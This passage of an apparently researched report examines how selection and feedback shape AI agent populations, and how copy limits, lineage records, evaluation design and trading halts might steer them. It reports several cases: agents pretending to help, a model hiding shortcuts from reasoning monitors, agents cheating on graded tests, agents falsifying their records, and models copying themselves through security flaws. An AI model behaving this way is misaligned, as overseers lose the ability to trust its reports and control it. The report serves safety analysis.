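| **95%** | 15% | 9% | 4% |
| **90%** | 8% | 2% | 0% |
| **85%** | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Even if AI depends entirely on people, people have to be right more than about 85.5% of the time for any helpfulness to survive. Once AI's own capacity reaches about 20% of people's, even perfect human accuracy is not enough.

These figures assume that people do nothing for AI between shocks. If they also reward it in normal times, and B is the size of the reward as a fraction of a copy's ordinary resources, selection favours help from every copy whenever

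(2s − 1) × B ≥ c

At 90% accuracy, a 12.5% reward is enough to offset a 10% disadvantage. Lo and Zhao note that this resembles Hamilton's rule, with the accuracy of people's choices in place of relatedness. People can therefore make helpfulness advantageous for AI without being related to it, which weakens Hendrycks's argument about cows. Customers already reward AI systems with money and attention, though only for help they can recognise.

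Selection may undermine the conditions that made helping people worthwhile. A lineage can put resources into its own ability to recover, and once this protects it more than helping would for the same resources, selection abruptly starts to favor self-recovery over helping. People also have a limited capacity to restore AI systems, and the AI population can grow so large that each system gains too little from helping to make it worthwhile. People may also stop checking which systems are helpful, because checking takes effort and those who don't check still get much of the benefit.

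People may also die out even if AI is somewhat helpful to them. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 simulations with the same starting conditions but different random shocks. In 52% of them, AI became helpful enough within ten human generations for the human population to keep growing. In one run with few early shocks, AI multiplied before it became helpful enough, and the human population declined towards zero. In the model, AI that cannot restore itself at all cannot drive people to extinction, because its own numbers collapse as theirs fall. Butler's optimism is justified as long as AI has this limitation, but the limitation may not last.

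The insurance also depends on copies in the same lineage acting independently. If they all did the same thing, a lineage could not have only a few of its copies help. In the example with perfect accuracy, always helping would then do better than never helping only if AI's own capacity were below about 0.6% of people's, instead of 20%. Lo and Zhao describe their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts, since nobody knows the true values of p, c or s.

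### When a harsher penalty favours pretence

People can also stop AI systems that seem self-directed from reproducing. In an example from Lo and Zhao, a system loses 10% of its successors by really helping, 15% by pretending to help and 20% by escaping human control. Evaluators misjudge 10% of the systems that neither pretend nor escape. The penalty is the share of successors that a system loses if evaluators judge it self-directed. The table shows how many successors each type leaves, compared with a self-directed system that faces no penalty.

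| Penalty | Self-directed | Helpful | Pretends to help | Escapes control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **10%** | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| **30%** | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| **90%** | 0.19 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

Systems that really help outcompete the others only when the penalty is between about 12% and 56%. Below that range, self-direction is still an advantage. Above it, helpful systems lose too many successors to mistaken judgements, while systems that give up a little more to pretend to help avoid that risk.

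More accurate evaluation would remove this problem. If evaluators misjudged 5% of systems instead of 10%, and pretending still carried a 15% disadvantage, selection would favour real help at any penalty above about 11%. If pretending carried a smaller disadvantage than real help, no penalty would favour help, so evaluators also need to make the disadvantage of pretending large.

### Disagreements about definitions, facts and timing

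If a company picks the most profitable agent because its rivals are doing the same, Hendrycks could call this natural selection, while Boudry and Friederich could call it domestication, even if they agreed on everything the company does. Either word becomes misleading when someone uses it to predict how the agent will behave.

The word "selfish" causes similar confusion. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) argues that language models have no drive to survive or dominate, because they produce output for others and take their goals from users. Living things evolved that drive because they die if they don't maintain themselves. If this is right, it is a reason to doubt that AI will want power for itself. But AI could still be selfish in Hendrycks's sense, since a system can spread at people's expense without wanting anything.

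Boudry disagrees with Müller and colleagues about a question of fact, which is whether the people who choose AI systems can see the traits that matter. Boudry believes that deceptive models have fewer successors, because developers notice and retrain them. Müller and colleagues believe that deception prevents people from telling which systems are safe. In Lo and Zhao's model, much of this disagreement is about the value of s. The answer probably varies between traits, since a customer can spot a slow agent more easily than one that lies only when nobody is checking.

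Another empirical question is whether feral AI would overwhelm people's defences or settle into an arms race with them. Biology has examples of both. Parasites rarely wipe out their hosts, but human hunters drove several large animals to extinction. Boudry treats those hunters as an exception because they were far more intelligent than their prey, and he expects well-behaved AI to help defend people. That defence depends on the well-behaved AI being as capable as the feral AI.

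Müller and colleagues see the first steps towards uncontrolled evolution and want regulation now. Boudry sees no sign that current methods are close to producing such evolution, but also supports banning agents that copy themselves in the wild. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators cannot act on the distinction between breeding and ecosystems until someone defines measurable thresholds. They want assessments to cover both the model and the whole system around it.

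A change for the worse might be slow to appear. In three of Lo and Zhao's simulated cases, people stopped controlling which AI systems could reproduce. The share of helpful systems still averaged at least 87% over the next human generation, even though selection was already moving it towards long-run values of 48%, 38% and 20%.

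## How selection and feedback can be steered or damped

People can change which agents get copied, how agents interact, or how strongly a population reacts to its own behaviour. A remedy for one may do nothing for the others. For instance, controlling copying did not protect accuracy in the token market.

### Limits on copying

Rana and Singh would forbid agents to rent cloud computers on their own or to deploy copies of themselves without supervision. Each variant of an agent would carry a digital signature that its developer could revoke. A host that checked signatures would refuse unknown variants and shut down any whose signature the developer had revoked.

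Such a barrier needn't be perfect. As with the false claim in the coding agents' notes, the spread dies out if each carrier produces fewer than one new carrier on average. If each escaped copy of an agent tries twenty computers before someone deletes it, the number of copies shrinks as long as more than 95% of the attempts fail. If each copy is deleted after five attempts, a failure rate above 80% is enough.

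The barrier works only on hosts that check signatures. Müller and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which language models copied themselves by exploiting security flaws in the host machines, and a similar break-in could bypass the check. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can also run the model on a computer that doesn't check signatures.

To find the systems that need such limits, Rana and Singh propose an "evolvability risk assessment". The assessor would examine the whole system around a model for five properties:

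- It can start new copies or instances by itself.
- Prompts, memories, tools or code persist from one version to the next.
- Rewriting, fine-tuning, merging or self-modification produces new variants.
- Rewards, benchmarks, sales or the need to avoid removal favour some variants over others.
- The agents have access to browsers, cloud services, robots or an institution's procedures.

The proposal is a short letter without data, and it states its thresholds as prohibitions rather than measured levels. Many ordinary systems have all five properties to some degree. A coding agent that keeps notes, starts helper agents and uses the internet would have all five if its owner kept whichever version scored best. Regulators would still have to decide how much of each property to allow.

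Rana and Singh also want developers to keep lineage records, which trace the prompts, memories, tools and merged models behind each version. With these records, counts of copies and measurements of a trait, someone could calculate both terms of the Price equation and see whether the trait was spreading through selection or through biased rewriting, which the donor game data could not show. A developer could also use the records to recall every descendant of a faulty prompt. But lineage records would miss a habit that passes between agents in messages, and some agents in the July 2026 incident falsified parts of their own records. Rana and Singh therefore ask for independent logs of high-risk actions.

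### Criteria that reach the traits that matter

When people choose what to copy, a trait can spread even if it isn't among their criteria. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, trained a small Qwen model on multiple-choice arithmetic and rewarded only correct answers. Each question came with a suggested answer that was sometimes wrong. When the suggestions in training were right at least half the time, the models followed almost every wrong suggestion in later tests. When the suggestions were right a quarter of the time or less, which is no better than guessing among the four options, they had almost no effect.

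Following suggestions earned rewards in some of those runs, so it was not purely a side effect. A simulation in the same paper gives a cleaner example, in which a trait that tended to accompany good answers spread even though it had no influence on the reward. The Price equation, applied to a model's outputs instead of a population of agents, closely accounted for the change in both experiments. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces another method for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

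Soubki and colleagues recommend measuring unwanted traits throughout training and suggest subtracting a penalty for them from the reward. But a penalty acts on whatever the developer measures, which may be only a sign of the trait. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes an example from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), a training run that put direct pressure on what the model wrote in its reasoning. Over the run, terms associated with shortcuts fell by 61% in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts also grew by 26%, the unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled.

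In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the model's reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. The pressure on its reasoning therefore probably caused the drop in mentions, though other parts of the training may have caused the increase in shortcuts. The run was small and was not used for any released model. At the end, the model still mentioned nearly two thirds of its shortcuts, so its reasoning remained useful as a guide, though less reliable than before.

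Selection among agents can favour the appearance of good behaviour in the same way. Suppose that 60 of a firm's 100 agents take no shortcuts, 30 take shortcuts and log them, and 10 take shortcuts without logging them. If the firm removes the 30, shortcuts become much rarer, but none of the remaining ones are logged. If shortcuts also make an agent more profitable, the agents that hide them will spread, and the logs will still show no shortcuts.

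Google avoids this by not using its monitors' output as a training signal, so it gives up the most direct way to train out the problems they find. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi quotes this policy and adds that the released model can often evade monitoring of its reasoning when it has a motive to, though its performance on hard tasks suffers.

Harris advised relying on objective tests instead of human impressions, but agents can learn to cheat on those tests too. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports results from a benchmark by the security start-up Gray Swan, which recorded how often agents cheated in 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, and above 10% for models from several other companies. At 4.1%, an agent with a hundred such opportunities a day would cheat about four times a day.

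Badly designed tests can teach a model to cheat. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an August 2026 experiment in which Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the most flawed automatically graded tasks it could find. The resulting model cheated readily on graded tasks. On conduct tests that did not involve grading or hacking, it behaved no worse than the ordinary model, unless the researchers told it that they would grade its answer and made the grader visible. This partly supports Harris, who expected objective tests to select less for deceiving people. But a developer who checked such a model only in ordinary conversation might well miss the cheating, which matters because much of an agent's work is on tasks that someone scores.

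Rewarding good traits in training may also improve behavior that the training didn't cover. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models* reports that OpenAI added a small share of conversations that rewarded truthfulness, fairness and similar traits to a model's usual training. The model improved on 44 of 53 tests. Training on health conversations alone also improved its results on tests of cheating and deception, so developers may not have to anticipate every situation. They still need to check for exceptions, since the model didn't improve on the other nine tests.

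### Testing agents together

Passing a test when run alone is weak evidence of how an agent will behave among other agents. Hammond and colleagues recommend testing agents with varied partners, simulating selection pressures, and checking how well the simulations match real deployments. A researcher could run a whole population of agents, replace a few or change one payment rule, and see which behaviours spread.

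But the number of combinations soon becomes unmanageable. Ten types of agent can form 715 different groups of four, and a hundred types can form about 4.4 million. Testers have to choose a sample, which may miss the dangerous combination. The results can also go out of date as soon as one company updates its model.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) shows how poorly tests of single agents predict what a team will do. Single agents and teams were asked to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. The agents had to choose which goal to favour, because catching 27 of the 28 cases among the 100 test patients would cost at least $1,445 per patient.

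Each team consisted of a manager and eight coders, all running on the same model. The manager divided the work among the coders, who could not message each other. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for programs written by teams than for programs written by a single agent. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the difference was about one point. On a second task, a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models tested, at three points. Neither a model's capability nor its result on one task reliably predicted its result on the other.

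### Making one agent responsible

The researchers then changed how the teams worked. The table shows the estimated gain in the share of sepsis cases caught, compared with the basic team and averaged over the models.

| Arrangement | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 (could be chance) |
| Written safety document | 15.2 |
| Named safety lead | 26.4 |
| Document and lead together | 31.8 |
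| Single agent, for comparison | 24.1 |

One of the coders served as safety lead, with responsibility for the whole program and permission to change any file. The manager wrote a document setting out the safety goals before work began. Group chat helped somewhat with two of the more capable models but was unreliable overall. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help either, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems.

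Srinivasan and colleagues attribute most of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data, less likely to notice that it missed patients, and less likely to fix the problem when they noticed it. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. They explained less on the news task, where the link was consistent for only one model. The document worked differently, since it made the programs more cautious without making the agents test more.

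More caution isn't always better, but the score counted only the cases caught, so a program that treated every patient would have scored 100%. The study also used only Claude models, and all the agents in a team had the same owner. Giving one agent authority is also risky, because the team then depends on its aims and judgement. In the July 2026 incident, for example, the coordinators helped to organise an attack.

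### Agent identifiers and reputation

Agents with different owners usually have no manager to appoint a lead, but they can track how others behave. An agent identifier is a credential, typically a cryptographic signature, that links messages to a particular agent and its owner. Identifiers make an agent more likely to know its partner's record, which is necessary for reputation to keep out free riders.

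An identifier is of little use if a cheat can get another one, and one person can hold a great many, as Moltbook showed. If cheating a client gains $500 and a new identifier costs $5, a bad record is hardly a punishment. Requiring a deposit of more than $500 would change that, but it would also keep out honest newcomers with little money.

It is also unclear what a reputation record should describe. If an owner replaces the model or prompt behind an identifier, a good reputation would belong to an agent that no longer exists. If every change required a new identifier, agents would lose their records with each update. The reputation experiments avoided these problems because the program guaranteed each agent's identity, so they are weak evidence about a market where agents can forge or discard identities.

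### Trading halts and price bands

A trading halt interrupts a feedback loop. Suppose each fall in price makes programs sell enough to cause a further fall 0.8 times as large. An initial fall of 1% would grow to 5% if the loop continued uninterrupted, but only to 2.44% if trading stopped after two responses. The halt helps if buyers arrive or the programs' owners intervene before trading resumes, but otherwise the selling continues where it left off.

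Futures prices recovered after the five-second pause during the flash crash of 2010. US regulators later approved price bands for individual shares. For most large companies, the band is usually 5% either side of the average price over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of the band for fifteen seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes.

On 24 August 2015, prices fell steeply as the US market opened, and price bands triggered 1,278 trading halts in 471 shares and funds, according to SEC staff. Many of the halts were in exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of shares. Arbitrageurs normally provide negative feedback by buying whichever of the fund and its basket is cheaper and selling the other, which keeps the two prices close. The halts interrupted this negative feedback as well as positive feedback, because arbitrageurs could not be sure what a basket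 was worth, or easily sell its contents, while some of its shares were halted or not yet trading. One large fund that tracks the S&P 500 briefly fell by about 26%, while the index fell by about 5%.

Traders may also anticipate a halt. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that stopped trading for fifteen minutes after a 5% fall in the main index and for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. On 7 January, the market reached both limits within half an hour of opening, and the regulator suspended the rule. Investors who feared being unable to sell later had a reason to sell at once, and the limits were so close together that prices had little room to steady. An AI agent that knows the limits could make the same calculation faster.

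Trading halts for the whole US market start when the S&P 500 falls 7%. They occurred on four days in March 2020, and on three of those days the index closed more than 7% down. A halt can stop trading programs from reacting to each other, but it can't remove good reasons to sell, such as the bad news about the pandemic that month. Those closes don't show that the halts failed, because nobody knows how far prices would have fallen without them.

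### Staggered updates and rate limits

Staggering lets only some agents respond at a time. In the crowd choosing between two equal routes, a step size of 6 made each route's share of the traffic swing between about 93% and 7%. If a random half of the agents updates in each round, the crowd near an even split responds as though the step size were 3, and it settles. This assumes that agents respond only to the latest congestion and don't later make up for the rounds they missed.

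Letting only a few agents reconsider at a time limits the swings between routes, even if agents always switch to the less crowded one. If 60% start on route 1 and a random tenth of all agents reconsider each round, the share on route 1 soon stays between about 47% and 54%.

The same delay does harm when a change is urgent. If route 1 stops working, about 35% of the agents that were on it will still be there after ten rounds. Each agent also benefits from reconsidering before its turn, so someone has to enforce the schedule. Kohli's simulations, in which spreading trades over several days reduced market-wide falls, also assumed that the agents complied.

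A rate limit caps how much any one agent can add to a loop. On the booking site, it removed the advantage of asking constantly. In a channel where three agents answer every message, each message draws two replies from the other two, so letting each agent answer only half the messages would stop the number of messages from growing each round. But an owner can get around a per-agent limit by running ten agents instead of one. Limits on owners are harder to evade, though they require identifiers that reliably link agents to their owners.

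### When remedies conflict

Variety among models reduces the chance that many agents make the same mistake, and differences between sellers can weaken collusion. But variety also makes oversight harder, because each new model multiplies the number of groups that testers would have to examine. Some of the added models may also be worse. On Gray Swan's figures, if a firm used only GPT-6.2 Astra, its agents would cheat at 0.8% of opportunities. If it divided the work equally between that model, one that cheats at 4.1% and one that cheats at 10%, the average would be about 5%, although the three might be less likely to fail at the same time.

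The most useful kind of variety among agents depends on the danger. In Kohli's model, using several providers limited the damage from one provider's error, but varying the agents' risk rules protected better against market-wide falls. Selection can also undo variety, because a firm that always copies its most profitable agent ends up with many closely related agents. To keep several types, the firm has to keep funding some that earn less.

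Identifiers have a similar drawback in markets. Agents that can recognise each other can reward cooperation, but sellers can also use identifiers to punish a rival that cuts its prices. A regulator might therefore want agents to identify themselves to clients and authorities while hiding some of their dealings from competitors.

### Rules in force, pledges and proposals

Financial markets have the most developed binding rules for interacting programs, and these apply whether or not a program uses AI. Besides the US bands and halts, the SEC requires brokers with direct access to exchanges to check orders before sending them. EU rules that took effect in 2018 require firms to test their trading algorithms and be able to cancel all their orders at once, and require exchanges to be able to slow the flow of orders and halt trading. None of these rules requires anyone to test how different firms'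 AI agents would behave together.

Outside finance, binding rules cover narrower parts of the problem. Since January 2026, California has banned firms from using a shared pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, or from coercing others into adopting the algorithm's prices. The law would probably not cover two sellers whose separate agents learned to keep prices high without any agreement. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers of high-risk systems that keep learning after release to reduce the risk of biased outputs feeding back into later operation. This requirement was originally due to take effect in August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone it.

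Rana and Singh argue that existing frameworks focus on a system's intended use, capability and oversight, and don't identify when the system has become a population of agents that persist, change and undergo selection. Their assessment would fill that gap, but it is still a proposal. In early 2026 the US standards agency NIST started work on standards for AI agents, including how to identify and authorise them. NIST standards are generally voluntary.

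Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet’s most advanced model yet* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary White House accord in 2026, pledging stronger internal controls, monitoring and detection. Internal monitoring might catch a group of one company's agents acting together, but it would help less when agents from several companies meet on a website that none of those companies runs.
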